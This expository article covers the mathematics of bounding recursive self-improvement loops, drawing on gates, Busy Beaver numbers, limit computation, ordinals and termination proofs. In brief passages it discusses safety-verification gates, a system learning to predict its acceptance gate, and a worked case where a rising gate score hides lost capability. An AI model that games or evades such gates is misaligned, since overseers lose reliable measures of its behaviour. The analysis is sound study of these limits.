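# Time bounds on iterated self-modification and recursive self-improvement

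## Self-improving processes and what it means to bound them

In recursive self-improvement, each version of a system helps to produce a better one, and the improvements include getting better at producing further versions. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the statistician I. J. Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person. Designing machines is one of those activities, so Good reasoned that such a machine could design a still better one, and he expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow.

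Good's argument does not specify how many redesigns would occur, how long each would take, or whether the series would end. Computability theory, proof theory, the theory of algorithms, and statistics all have ways to limit such processes. An upper bound is a value that the number of steps or the running time cannot exceed, though the true value may be far smaller. A lower bound is a value that the number of steps or the running time must reach, at least on some inputs. Termination means only that the process stops after finitely many steps, and a proof of termination may give no limit on how many.

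### The self-improvement loop

A program can rewrite itself without getting better. *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015) distinguishes self-modification, such as a computer virus disguising its own code to escape detection, from self-improvement and from recursive self-improvement. On this account, only recursive self-improvement could replace the original algorithm with a completely different approach, and do so several times.

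Self-improvement usually takes the form of a loop, which *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) describes with two programs and a test. In each round, some mechanism, possibly the current program p itself, generates a proposal q, a candidate modification of p. The test, called a gate and written V(p, q), must always finish and return 1 or 0. If it returns 1, q replaces p for the next round, which is called an accepted step; otherwise p stays in place. In practice the gate may be a suite of regression tests, a reward model trained to score outputs, or an automated reviewer.

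"Better" therefore means better by the gate's measure. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveyed 1,250 papers and found that nearly all study improvement against a fixed, external evaluator. It reserves "open-ended" for systems that also change the criteria of improvement. A score with a fixed maximum limits how many times a system can improve only while those criteria stay the same.

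*A Formulation of Recursive Self-Improvement and Its Possible Efficiency* (Wang, 2018) gives a small example. Four programs, p₁ to p₄, have the scores 1 to 4, and a lower score is better. Each program proposes a successor at random, with its own fixed probabilities. p₃ proposes each of the four with probability 1/4, while p₂ proposes p₁ with probability 3/4 and p₃ with probability 1/4. The sample run starts at p₃, which proposes p₄. The gate rejects p₄ because its score is worse. Then p₃ proposes p₂, which the gate accepts, and p₂ proposes p₁, which it also accepts. No later proposal can replace p₁ because it has the lowest score.

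### Four quantities

Wang's run contains three proposals and two accepted steps. A loop that starts at p₃ can never have more than two accepted steps, since only two programs are better, but the number of proposals has no upper bound. Half of what p₃ generates is either p₄ or p₃ again, and the gate rejects both. The probability of twenty rejections in a row is therefore about one in a million, and any number in a row is possible. On average, the loop needs only 8/3 proposals to get from p₃ to p₁.

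Computing time is a third quantity, since generating and testing each proposal takes time. Wang also simulated the loop on randomly generated sets of up to 2²⁰ programs, about a million. The average number of proposals needed to reach the best program grew only about as fast as the logarithm of the number of programs. However, each program's score was the expected number of proposals still needed to reach the best one, and Wang acknowledges that calculating these scores beforehand took longer than going through every program to find the best.

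Parallel machines can shorten calendar time, and waiting for hardware, experiments or human reviewers can lengthen it, without changing the amount of computation. In *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) study agents that rewrite their own prompts, code and tools around a fixed language model. They calculate how many evaluation records a gate needs before it can accept a change, and note that these counts do not guarantee when the data will arrive. The calendar time for one pass through the self-improvement loop is its generation time.

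None of these quantities measures how much the system has gained. Moser and colleagues construct a case in which the system gets worse as its measured score rises. There are 100 tasks, and a gate counts how many a program solves within a time limit. The starting program solves all 100, but too slowly for any to count, so its score is 0. Each update makes one more task fast and breaks another. After 50 accepted updates, with no cheating and the gate working as designed, the score has risen from 0 to 50, while the number of tasks the program can solve given enough time has fallen from 100 to 50.

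### Three ways to end

A loop can end because it has reached the best program, as Wang's does at p₁, or because no acceptable proposal remains even though better programs exist. Cai and colleagues show that there may be little warning of the second case. They describe two systems facing four equally likely tasks. Both start by solving one task and adopt the same first modification, which adds a second. In one system the next modification adds a third task, while in the other every later modification leaves performance unchanged, so the system stays at two tasks out of four indefinitely. No measurement at the first step distinguishes the two systems, because they differ only in what later modifications do.

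The remaining possibility is that the budget runs out. Moser and colleagues analyse a search procedure with three limits: at most B proposals, at most T_E computing steps to generate each one, and at most T steps to test it. The procedure tests the current program, then generates and tests the proposals one by one, and returns either the first that scores higher or the message "no improvement found". Leaving aside the overhead of simulation, the total cost cannot exceed

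T + B × (T_E + T)

computing steps. With a thousand proposals and a billion steps for each of the two time limits, this comes to about two trillion steps, or 33 minutes at a billion steps a second. The bound is perfectly usable, but the message at the end of the 33 minutes covers only those thousand proposals and only what they do within a billion steps. The next proposal might have been an improvement.

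### Two worked bounds

If a score can rise by at most M in total, and each accepted step adds at least d, then at most M/d steps can be accepted. Cai and colleagues prove a version of this for their agents, whose expected reward lies between 0 and 1. An agent that starts at 0.6 and gains at least 0.01 with each adopted update can adopt at most 40 updates. The bound holds only with high probability, because their gate estimates performance from samples. It also assumes that the mix of user tasks does not change.

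The bound of M/d accepted steps requires each accepted step to raise the score by at least d. Without that minimum, the gains could be 0.2, then 0.1, then 0.05, halving each time. The score would then rise from 0.6 towards 1 without reaching it, and the number of accepted steps would be infinite. A strictly rising score with a ceiling therefore does not by itself guarantee termination. M/d also does not limit the number of proposals, since the loop may reject any number of them between two accepted steps.

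A self-improvement loop must terminate if the number of possible programs is finite and every accepted step raises the score, however slightly. Suppose every program is a string of 100 bits. No program can occur twice, because it would need two different scores, so the loop can accept at most 2¹⁰⁰ − 1 steps, or about 1.3×10³⁰. At a billion steps a second, that many steps would take about 4×10¹³ years, nearly three thousand times the age of the universe, so the bound proves that the loop stops but is too large to be useful in practice.

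The bound of 2¹⁰⁰ − 1 steps is the smallest that follows from this premise alone. If no two programs have the same score, and the loop starts at the lowest-scoring program with a mechanism that always proposes the next one up, it takes exactly 2¹⁰⁰ − 1 steps. A smaller bound requires a further premise about how proposals arise or how much each one adds to the score.

A typical case can differ greatly from that worst case. Suppose the mechanism picks uniformly at random from all 2¹⁰⁰ programs, and the gate rejects any that are no better than the current one. Each accepted step then lands, on average, about halfway up the remaining ranks. Starting from the worst program, the expected number of accepted steps is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(2¹⁰⁰ − 1), which is about 70. The expected number of proposals needed to reach the best program is still 2¹⁰⁰. Almost all of the work is now in rejected proposals,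 which a count of accepted steps leaves out.

### From termination to a usable number

The weakest guarantee about stopping is termination, which means that the process eventually stops. A stronger guarantee is a computable bound, which means that one program can take the starting state of any process in a class and calculate an upper limit on its steps. The method must cover the whole class and work before the run is over, since any single run that ends has some number above its step count. In some families, every process stops, but no program can calculate a limit on the steps from the length of the starting program.

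The number 2¹⁰⁰ − 1 is a computable bound, because the bound for programs of n bits is 2ⁿ − 1, which anyone can calculate in advance. Other computable bounds are so much larger that logicians index them with ordinals, numbers that continue past all the whole numbers.

A polynomial bound is a stronger guarantee. It grows no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n² or n³, whereas 2ⁿ doubles with every additional bit. Computer scientists often treat "polynomial" as a rough synonym for "feasible", which works well for large inputs. The strongest guarantee, however, is a bound that is small enough to be useful once the actual exponent and constants are included. At n = 100, for example, n² is 10,000, while n¹⁰ is 10²⁰.

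| Upper bound | Steps when n = 100 | Time at a billion steps a second |
|---|---|---|
| n² | 10⁴ | 10 microseconds |
| 10¹² × n² | 10¹⁶ | about 116 days |
| n¹⁰ | 10²⁰ | about 3,200 years |
| 2ⁿ − 1 | about 1.3×10³⁰ | about 4×10¹³ years |

The bounds n² and n¹⁰ are both polynomial, but only n² is of practical use here. An exponential bound can even be the better one when n is small, since 2³⁰ steps take about a second. The assumed speed of a billion accepted steps a second is also far too generous for a system that has to test each new version of itself. If each accepted step took a day to test, the 10,000 steps in the top row of the table would take 27 years.

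### Why both directions matter

People who fear a runaway process want a low upper bound on the number of self-improvement steps or on what those steps can achieve, while people building a system meant to keep improving want assurance that it will not stop too soon.

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) compares the disputed range of outcomes to a nuclear reactor, whose behavior depends on how many new neutrons each neutron produces. If improvements in intelligence return too little further improvement, the result is a "fizzle". Returns just above the break-even point give "combustion", a gradual speeding-up of economic growth, and returns far above it give an "explosion". The difference matters to Yudkowsky because these positions have very different consequences for policy. The number of rounds does not distinguish the outcomes, because a fizzle, as Yudkowsky describes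 it, can go through endless rounds of reinvestment whose results quickly converge, while an explosion might need only a few.

Scrivens (2026), in the single-author preprint *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, most explicitly requires that self-improvement continue. The preprint sets two conditions for a gate that accepts or rejects modifications. The probabilities of accepting an unsafe modification must have a finite sum over all steps, and the probabilities of accepting a safe one must sum to infinity. The second condition rules out a gate that meets the first trivially by rejecting everything. If the second sum were finite, the system would almost surely stop improving after finitely many steps. Scrivens counts that as a failure, though someone worried about an intelligence explosion might welcome it.

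Scrivens calls the infinite sum the weakest condition that rules out an idle gate, and it allows acceptance to be very slow. Suppose that every proposal is safe and that the gate accepts the nth one with probability 1/n. The probabilities add up to infinity, so the condition holds, yet the first million proposals yield only about 14 accepted steps on average. A guarantee that acceptance never stops can therefore be as uninformative about the next decade as a guarantee that it eventually stops. If the score is bounded and each accepted step has to add at least d, the limit of M/d applies and acceptance must end. A loop that accepts improvements forever therefore needs either an unbounded score or gains that can become arbitrarily small.

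## Processes that stop at a time no program can predict

Some processes are certain to stop, yet no program can calculate in advance how long they might take. The reason is the halting problem, the task of deciding from a program's code whether it will eventually stop or run forever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no single procedure solves this problem for every program, as Quanta Magazine's *Busy Beaver Hunters Reach Numbers That Overwhelm Ordinary Math* (2025) recounts. His proof uses an idealized computer, now called a Turing machine, with a finite number of internal states and an endless tape of cells. At each step the machine reads one cell. The symbol there and the machine's current state determine what it writes, which way it moves along the tape, and which state comes next.

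### The Busy Beaver function

In 1962 the mathematician Tibor Radó used the halting problem to define the Busy Beaver numbers. Consider all machines with n states and the two symbols 0 and 1, each started on a tape of zeros. BB(n) is the largest number of steps taken by any of these machines that eventually halts. Aaronson (2020), in *The Busy Beaver Frontier*, points out that BB(n) is a definite whole number for every n, since there are only finitely many n-state machines and a finite set of halting times has a maximum. There are 6,561 two-state machines, and the longest-running one that halts stops at its sixth step, so BB(2) is 6. BB(3) is 21 and BB(4) is 107.

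*Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) proves that BB(5) = 47,176,870. A contributor known only as mxdys released the proof in spring 2024, written for Coq, a program that checks formal proofs. It determines whether each of 181,385,789 five-state machines halts. Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock had found the machine that halts after 47,176,870 steps in 1989, and a modern computer can easily run it to the end. The hard part was proving that the machines still running after that many steps would never halt. One of them settles into a loop only after more than 5.41×10⁵¹ steps, far too many to simulate one by one.

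For six states, only lower bounds are known. They are written using the notation 10↑↑k, which means a tower of k tens, each the exponent of the one below, so 10↑↑3 is a 1 followed by ten billion zeros. In June 2025, mxdys found a six-state machine that halts after more than 10↑↑10↑↑10↑↑8.10 steps, which is still the record on BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)*. The height of this tower is itself a tower of tens, and the height of that second tower is a tower of slightly more than eight tens.

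There is no proved upper bound. On 30 October 2026, mxdys's list still had 1,303 undecided six-state machines. Researchers have singled out one machine, Antihydra, as especially hard. Whether it halts depends on a sequence of whole numbers that starts at 8, in which each number x is followed by 3x/2 if x is even and by (3x − 1)/2 if x is odd. Antihydra halts only if, at some point, the sequence has included more than twice as many odd numbers as even ones. Blanchard and colleagues cite an estimate that puts the probability of this below one in 10²²⁴'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰, but nobody has proved that it never happens.

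Even an exact description of how a machine behaves may not settle whether it halts. Researchers at Google DeepMind and the University of Cambridge used a system based on the Gemini language model to study 11 six-state machines that had no documented analysis. According to iXBT's *ИИ Google DeepMind самостоятельно вывел и доказал математические закономерности для 11 машин* (2026), the system found rules that cover many steps at once and proved them in the proof checker Lean 4. It is still unknown whether any of the 11 machines halts.

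### Why no computable function keeps up

Suppose a program could calculate, for every n, some number f(n) at least as large as BB(n). Running an n-state machine for f(n) steps would then show whether it ever halts, because a machine still running after that many steps would never halt. That would solve the halting problem, which no program can do, so no computable function is an upper bound on BB(n) for all n.

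This argument does not rule out a computable function that exceeds BB(n) for infinitely many n. Aaronson gives a second proof that does. Let f be any computable function, such as 2ⁿ or 10↑↑n, and let c be the number of states in a machine that computes it. For each n, a larger machine can write n on the tape, compute f(n), and then idle for more than f(n) steps before halting. Writing n takes only about log n extra states, so the larger machine has roughly c + log n states. For all sufficiently large n, that is fewer than n states, so BB(n) is larger than f(n).

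### A family with no common bound

A self-modifying program can simulate a Turing machine by rewriting itself. The program's text contains a description of an n-state machine and the current contents of its tape. In each round, the program writes a new version of itself in which the machine has advanced by one step, and it stops when the machine halts. If a version's score is the number of steps the machine has taken, the gate accepts every new version as an improvement.

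Every program whose inner machine halts stops after finitely many accepted steps. The starting program is short, because the machine can be described in about n log₂ n bits plus a smaller amount proportional to n, and the code that simulates it has a fixed length. If one program could calculate a limit on the accepted steps for these programs from the length of the starting program, it could also be used to compute an upper bound on BB(n) for every n, which no program can do.

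The simple bounds from the previous section do not help. Every accepted step adds 1 to the score, so the limit of M/d applies with d = 1, but M is now the final score, which nobody can calculate from the length. The limit of 2ⁿ − 1 assumed that every version has n bits, whereas these programs grow as the machine uses more tape. With a fixed tape of s cells, an n-state machine would have at most n × s × 2ˢ configurations, so it would either halt within that many steps or repeat a configuration and loop forever. For a million cells the limit has more than 300,000 digits, so it is computable but of no practical use.

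For every halting process, some program prints a correct bound on its running time, but no single program prints a correct bound for every starting length. The first claim is trivial because it does not require anyone to know which program is correct. If a process takes 107 steps, for example, the program "print 107" is enough. The claim holds for any particular AI system that eventually stops improving, and the impossibility result does not prevent an engineer who studies that system from finding a good bound for it. Any finite collection of halting processes also has a common bound, such as 47,176,870 steps for all halting five-state machines.

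A single method, running the program and counting, gives the right number for every member of the family, but only once the run is over. A method that had to return a number for every machine, without being told which ones halt, would again solve the halting problem.

A bound can also exist without being provable from a given set of axioms. Blanchard and colleagues describe a 748-state machine that halts only if ZF, a standard set of axioms for mathematics, contains a contradiction. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, ZF cannot prove its own consistency if it is consistent. It therefore cannot prove any upper limit on BB(748), because running the machine for that many steps would then prove that the machine never halts.

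### Answers that change for the last time

The longest known run of a halting five-state machine was 134,467 steps in 1983 and 47,176,870 steps in 1989. The 1989 record was never broken, but for 35 years nobody could be sure that it was the maximum. As Aaronson explains in *Busy Beaver Updates*, someone can have the correct value without knowing that it is correct, because knowing requires a proof that every machine still running will never halt.

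Joseph Shoenfield, Hilary Putnam and E. Mark Gold developed the theory of such processes between 1959 and 1967. In a limit computation, a program gives an answer at every round and may revise it, but only finitely many times for each question. The answer it settles on counts as the output, even though no signal marks the last revision. Such programs can answer exactly the yes-or-no questions that an ordinary program could answer if it had a perfect solver for the halting problem.

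*A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (Lu, 2026) gives an example in which a system revises its answer at most once, yet no program can predict when the answer becomes final. For each Turing machine, a system starts with the answer 0, meaning "does not halt". Each round, the system simulates the machine for one more step, and if the machine halts, the system changes its answer permanently to 1. If a program could calculate from any machine's description a round after which the answer no longer changes, one could run the system up to that round, read off the answer, and so solve the halting problem, which no program can do.

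This family includes a system for every machine, so there is no need to pick out the machines that halt. Running a system and counting also fails, because an answer of 0 looks the same whether or not it is final. Each system accepts at most one change, but there is no computable bound on the number of rounds before the last change. Where more revisions are possible, an ordinal can limit their number, as the next section explains.

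The same obstacle applies to stopping rules that do not prove the answer is final. Lu shows that if a computable rule always stopped at a round where the answer happened to be correct, an ordinary program could answer the question. So a rule such as "stop when the score has not changed for several rounds" must fail on some of these systems, though it can work well on a narrower class. Lu tested a rule of this kind on synthetic learning tasks, stopping once two successive checks on 128 inputs showed no change in the system's predictions. In one setting, where nine-tenths of the inputs came from a narrow set of common cases and the rest from the full range, the rule stopped with an error rate above 2% in 193 of 600 trials.

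Predicting when a process will do something for the last time can be even harder than predicting when it will halt. Aaronson proposed a variant of the Busy Beaver contest in which a machine beeps whenever it enters a certain state. The goal is to find the latest final beep among the n-state machines that beep only finitely often. According to BusyBeaverWiki's *Beeping Busy Beaver*, the time of that beep, as a function of n, is uncomputable even with a perfect solver for the halting problem.

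### What self-revision cannot leave behind

Lu uses computability theory mainly to ask which problems a system could come to solve by rewriting itself. The system may replace its problem-solving code, the code that proposes changes and the code that evaluates them. There is no fixed limit on the number of revisions. Let A be the outside information the system can consult. If the process eventually gives the right yes-or-no answer to every instance of a problem, a single fixed program with access to A can also solve that problem. The proof is by simulation. Each rewrite is a computation, so the fixed program can carry out the rewrites one after another and then run the result.

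Finite self-revision therefore cannot produce a solver for the halting problem of machines that have access to A. Adding levels, such as a program that improves the improver, does not change this as long as the number of levels is finite on each input. New outside information can extend what the system can solve, but the analysis must then include that information too.

The result concerns what a system can solve given unlimited time, so it leaves the system much room to improve. Lu gives the example of a system that stores more and more answers to a computable problem in a table. It could answer an ever larger range of inputs quickly, and keep improving this way forever, without solving anything previously uncomputable. Lu states that neither this theorem nor the paper's experiments limit the rate of future self-improvement. No ordinary computer program can solve the problems the theorem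 excludes, so the theorem does little to settle how capable an AI system could become in practice.

Lu also describes a case in which a system can be certain that it has finished learning. A teacher has a hidden rule that adds up some of the last three binary digits of a number and answers 0 if the sum is even and 1 if it is odd. Suppose the answers for 3, 5 and 6 are 0, 1 and 1. Two rules still fit, one that adds the last two digits and one that uses only the third digit from the right. Asking about 6 didn't help, because the answers for 3 and 5 already determined the answer for 6. Lu's protocol would reject that question and ask about 1 instead, which settles the rule for every whole number.

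In general, if r independent answers determine the whole rule, the protocol needs at most r questions, and no deterministic learner can guarantee fewer. The system may rewrite the code that chooses its questions. A fixed check rejects any question whose answer is already determined and, if necessary, takes a replacement from a list supplied in advance, so bad rewrites cannot prevent the protocol from finishing.

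The guarantee depends on knowing beforehand which features of the input the rule can use and how many of them are independent. No program can work this out from arbitrary code. Lu's proof uses a feature that equals 1 on input n if a given Turing machine halts within n steps, and 0 otherwise. Deciding whether that feature is always 0 means deciding whether the machine ever halts.

Rewriting the question-chooser had mixed results in Lu's experiments. After the kinds of input changed, the share of inputs whose answers were already certain averaged 50% over the course of learning with rewriting and 9% without it. A simple rule that chose the most informative question from the current sample averaged 53% with less than a tenth of the computation.

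### Recognizing an improvement

A gate runs into the halting problem when it has to judge what a program will eventually do. Moser and colleagues give a program a score of 1 if it halts on input 0 and outputs 1, and 0 otherwise. An ideal gate V would always halt, and would accept a proposal q exactly when q scored higher than the current program p.

To prove that no such gate exists, suppose that V is one, and let p be a program that outputs 0. Let q be a program that computes V(p, q), the gate's decision on q, and then outputs 0 if V accepts and 1 if V rejects. Kleene's recursion theorem guarantees that a program can use its own description in this way. Since V always halts, so does q. If V accepts q, q outputs 0 and is no improvement. If V rejects q, q outputs 1 and is an improvement, so V is wrong in both cases.

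Moser and colleagues acknowledge that this is close to a restatement of Rice's theorem, which dates from 1953. That theorem concerns properties of what a program computes, rather than how its code is written or how long it takes. No program can decide such a property for all programs unless every program has it or none does. For a fixed p, "scores higher than p" is such a property. However, the new proof constructs a specific proposal on which a given gate fails, and the same construction works for a task that looks easier.

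The easier task is to return one improvement if the list of proposals contains any, rather than to judge every proposal. The search procedure may read the code that generates the list. Moser and colleagues show that no search procedure that always halts can do this either. For any such procedure, they construct a generator whose first proposal, q, runs the search on that same generator and outputs 0 if the search returns q, and 1 otherwise. All the other proposals are copies of p. If the search returns q, then q outputs 0 and is no better than p; otherwise q outputs 1, and the search has missed the only improvement on the list.

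Letting the gate make random choices does not help either. Suppose a gate flips coins, always reaches a decision, and is wrong with probability at most 1/3 for every pair of programs. Only finitely many sequences of coin flips can occur for a given pair, so a deterministic program could go through them all, calculate the exact probability of acceptance, and accept if it is at least 1/2. That program would be the ideal gate that the first theorem rules out. A later section covers gates that estimate performance from test samples, which give a different kind of guarantee.

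Keeping the gate's code secret makes it harder for anyone to construct the bad proposal, but the proposal still exists. A system that sees which of its proposals the gate accepts may also learn to predict the gate. The theorems do not cover gates that consult a person. They are worst-case results, so a gate could accept every improvement its proposer generates and still fail on the program q in the proof. Moser and colleagues say that the theorems do not rule out self-improvement or useful gates for restricted kinds of program.

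### Gates with a time limit

The guarantee holds again if the gate scores programs only on what they do within a set time. The search procedure in the previous section considers at most B proposals and tests each for at most T steps. If the generator produces all B proposals within its own time limit, and at least one scores higher within T steps than the current program, the search always returns such a proposal. The self-referring program q no longer breaks the guarantee, because it would have to run the entire search inside itself. This takes more than T steps, so q runs out of time and scores 0. The limits can vary, provided the gate can calculate them before testing starts.

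As T increases, a program's measured score on a single input can change at most once, from 0 to 1, like the answers in Lu's example. Choosing any particular T therefore means guessing that the score has reached its final value, and no algorithm can calculate a large enough T for every program from that program's code.

The example in which a rising score hides a loss of ability relies on this gap, and none of its programs refers to the gate. After i updates, the program answers the first i of its 100 tasks immediately and fails the last i. On the tasks in between, it waits T + 1 steps and then answers correctly, but too late to count.

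A slightly longer time limit would reveal the loss, and Moser and colleagues recommend occasionally testing with a larger budget. They leave open how fast such losses can grow when the system generating the proposals adapts to the test schedule.

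## Falling ranks and the step counts they allow

The usual way to prove that a process stops is to assign each of its states a rank, a value that falls at every step and cannot fall forever. Schmitz (2014), in *Complexity Bounds for Ordinal-Based Termination*, traces this technique to Turing and Robert Floyd, and asks how much one can learn about running time from such a proof.

When a rank is a whole number, its starting value limits the number of accepted steps. If a program fails 40 of its tests and the gate accepts only versions that fail fewer, the number of failures is a rank, and the loop can accept at most 40 changes. The limit of M/d accepted steps works the same way, because the gap between the current score and the ceiling, divided by d and rounded down, falls by at least 1 at every accepted step.

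Every deterministic process that stops has a whole-number rank, the number of steps it has left. Schmitz points out that no program can calculate this number in general, and that a rank of this kind is often too hard to find or check. Other ranks can be much simpler to describe, but they do not immediately give a bound on the number of steps.

### Ranks with two parts

Suppose a program can improve itself through minor adjustments or major redesigns. It has *a* redesigns left, and its current design allows *b* more adjustments. An adjustment lowers *b* by 1. A redesign lowers *a* by 1 and resets *b*, possibly to a much larger number. We rank states (*a*, *b*) by *a* and use *b* only to break ties, so (2, 1,000,000) ranks below (3, 0). Every adjustment or redesign then lowers the rank.

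The program must eventually stop, because it can make only finitely many adjustments between redesigns and at most *a* redesigns in total. However, nothing so far limits the number of steps. From (1, 0), a redesign could lead to (0, K) for any K, allowing K more steps, and the termination proof would be the same.

A bound on the number of steps requires a limit on how far b can rise at once. Let a counter n start at 1 and rise by 1 at each step. While b is positive, the program makes adjustments, each of which lowers b by 1. When b is 0, the program redesigns itself, which lowers a by 1 and sets b to 2ⁿ. The program stops at (0, 0).

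From (3, 0), the first step leads to (2, 2). Two adjustments later the state is (2, 0) and n is 4, so the next redesign leads to (1, 16). After sixteen more adjustments n is 21, and the last redesign sets b to 2²¹, or 2,097,152. The whole process takes 2,097,173 steps. A program that starts from (4, 0) still has one redesign left after that many steps, when n is 2,097,174, so its total number of steps has about 631,000 digits.

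Other limits on the jump give very different totals:

| Value of b after a redesign | Steps from (3, 0) | Steps from (4, 0) | Steps from (10, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3,003 | 4,004 | 10,010 |
| n | 14 | 30 | 2,046 |
| n² | 182 | 33,672 | a number with 290 digits |
| 2ⁿ | 2,097,173 | a number with about 631,000 digits | roughly a tower of seven 2s with 2,097,174 at the top |

The termination proof is the same whatever value b takes after a redesign, but the bound on the number of steps depends on that value. If b is never more than c after a redesign, a program that starts at (a, b) takes at most a × (c + 1) + b steps, which is a bound an engineer could use. If b is reset to n, the number of steps taken so far, each extra redesign roughly doubles the total. With n², each one roughly doubles the number of digits in the total, and with 2ⁿ, the new total is roughly 2 raised to the previous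 total.

### Ordinals

Ordinals put whole numbers, pairs and more complicated ranks on a single scale. The first ordinal after all the whole numbers is ω, followed by ω+1, ω+2 and so on. The first after all of these is ω·2, and the first after every ordinal of the form ω·a+b is ω². The pair (a, b) corresponds to ω·a+b, so ranks made of pairs lie below ω².

Only whole numbers lie below ω, so the first step of a descent from ω must lead to some whole number K, and at most K more steps can follow. Every descent from ω is therefore finite, but there is no maximum length because K can be any size.

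Suppose the program can also replace its method of producing redesigns, and each replacement brings a new supply of redesigns. Its rank is then a triple, which lies below ω³. Ranks with k numbers lie below ωᵏ, and ω^ω comes after all of these. Exponents can also contain ω, as in ω^(ω^ω), and ε₀ is the first ordinal above every such tower. Every descent from ε₀ is also finite, though this is harder to prove.

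### Goodstein sequences and the hydra

In 1944 Reuben Goodstein used ranks below ε₀ to prove that a certain kind of sequence always reaches zero, though it can rise for a very long time first. Each sequence starts with a whole number written as a sum of powers of 2, with the exponents written in the same way. Each step replaces every occurrence of the base with the next whole number, then subtracts 1.

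For example, 4 is 2², so the first step gives 3³ − 1, which is 26. In base 3, 26 is 2·3² + 2·3 + 2. The next step turns this into 2·4² + 2·4 + 2 − 1, which is 41, and the sequence continues with 60, 83 and 109.

Replacing the base with ω gives the rank of a term. The rank of 4 is ω^ω, the rank of 26 is ω²·2 + ω·2 + 2, and the rank of 41 is ω²·2 + ω·2 + 1. Changing the base leaves the rank unchanged and subtracting 1 lowers it, so the ranks fall even while the numbers rise. A sequence that starts at 3 reaches zero in 5 steps, while one that starts at 4 takes 3 × 2^402,653,211 − 3 steps, a number with about 121 million digits.

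Laurence Kirby and Jeff Paris published another example in 1982, a game in which Hercules fights a hydra. The hydra is a tree whose heads are the end points of its branches. On the nth turn, Hercules cuts off one head. If the head grew directly from the root, nothing grows back. Otherwise, the hydra grows n new copies of the point the head grew from, together with everything still attached above that point. The copies all grow from the point one segment further down.

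A hydra with a single stalk of three segments has rank ω^ω. The first cut leaves two heads at the end of one segment, with rank ω². The second leaves three stalks of two segments each, with rank ω·3. If Hercules always cuts a head attached directly to the root when there is one, he wins after 37 cuts. Cutting in a different order can change the number of cuts, but Hercules always wins because every cut lowers the rank. With a stalk of four segments, the number of cuts can exceed any tower of exponents that would fit in a book.

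Both proofs rely on the fact that every descent below ε₀ is finite. Peano arithmetic, the standard system of axioms for the whole numbers, cannot prove this fact. This is because Gerhard Gentzen showed in 1936 that the fact, together with elementary reasoning, implies that Peano arithmetic is consistent, and Peano arithmetic, like ZF, cannot prove its own consistency if it is consistent.

Gentzen's result left open whether a different proof of Goodstein's theorem might work within Peano arithmetic. Kirby and Paris showed that none does, because the theorem implies the consistency of Peano arithmetic. Peano arithmetic can still prove that the sequence from any particular starting number reaches zero, but not that this holds for every starting number. Kirby and Paris also proved a corresponding result for the hydra.

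Unlike the Busy Beaver numbers, these step counts are computable. Every Goodstein sequence ends, so a program with enough time and memory can find the length of any one by generating its terms and counting them.

Very short programs can have the same property. Nivasch and Shiboli (2023), in *Ordinals and recursively defined functions on the reals*, study generalizations of a two-line algorithm M. If x is negative, M(x) is −x. Otherwise, M(x) is half of M(x − M(x − 1)). M(1) is 1/8 and M(2) is 1/2¹⁰, but M(3) is a fraction whose denominator has about 464 million digits. M halts on every input, yet Peano arithmetic cannot prove that it halts on every whole number. Nivasch and Shiboli prove that many variants also halt, including one that divides by 3 rather than 2.

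### The strength of a termination proof

Schmitz takes up the logician Georg Kreisel's question of what we learn from a proof in a particular formal system beyond the fact that the theorem is true. If the theorem is that a program always halts, the system used for the proof limits how fast the program's running time can grow. Logicians express this limit with the fast-growing hierarchy, a sequence of functions indexed by ordinals.

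*Ackermannian and Primitive-Recursive Bounds with Dickson's Lemma* (Figueira, Figueira and colleagues, 2010) starts the hierarchy with F₀(x) = x + 1. The value of each later function at x is the result of applying the previous function x + 1 times, starting from x, so F₁(x) = 2x + 1 and F₂(x) = 2ˣ⁺¹(x + 1) − 1. At x = 3, the first three functions equal 4, 7 and 63, while F₃(3) is more than 2^(2^(2⁷⁰)).

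At ω the definition changes to F_ω(x) = F_x(x), so the input also determines which function to use. F_ω eventually outgrows every function with a whole-number index. It grows at about the rate of the Ackermann function, which no program can compute if it has to set each loop's number of repetitions before the loop starts. The function after F_ω applies F_ω repeatedly, and the hierarchy continues in this way through larger ordinals.

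*Fundamental sequences and fast-growing hierarchies for the Bachmann-Howard ordinal* (Fernández-Duque and Weiermann, 2024) explains how a fast-growing hierarchy of functions F_α measures the strength of a theory. Each theory of arithmetic has a proof-theoretic ordinal, which for Peano arithmetic is ε₀. If a theory proves that a program halts on every input, then some F_α with α below the theory's ordinal bounds the program's running time. So if Peano arithmetic proves that a self-improvement loop stops from every starting program, the loop takes at most F_α(n) steps from a starting program of length n, for some fixed α below ε₀.

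The lengths of Goodstein sequences eventually outgrow every such F_α, which is another way to see that Peano arithmetic cannot prove that they all end. Similarly, for the algorithm M, 1/M(n) grows as fast as F_ε₀(n − 7) for whole numbers n ≥ 8, according to Nivasch and Shiboli.

Weaker theories give lower limits. If a theory allows induction only for statements of the form "some number passes this mechanical test", each running time it can prove finite has a bound at a whole-number level of the hierarchy. But even F₃ is far too large for practical use, so a weaker theory alone does not produce a usable bound.

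A strong theory can also prove that short processes stop. A proof that the loop with 40 failing tests stops could use all of set theory, and the loop would still accept at most 40 changes. The strength of the theory limits the slowest process its proofs can cover, but it can't be used to estimate how long a particular process will take.

### Control functions

To get a step count from a falling rank, one also needs a control function, which limits how much the rank's size can grow in one step. Schmitz defines the size of an ordinal as the largest whole number in its written form, so ω·3 + 7 has size 7, while ω·2 + 1,000 has size 1,000 even though it is a lower rank. Under a control function g, a rank of size s can be followed only by one of size at most g(s).

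A given starting size and control function allow only finitely many ranks at each step, so the possible descents form a tree with finitely many branches at every point. No path in this tree is infinite, so by Kőnig's lemma the whole tree is finite and there is a longest descent. A length theorem gives an upper bound on its length.

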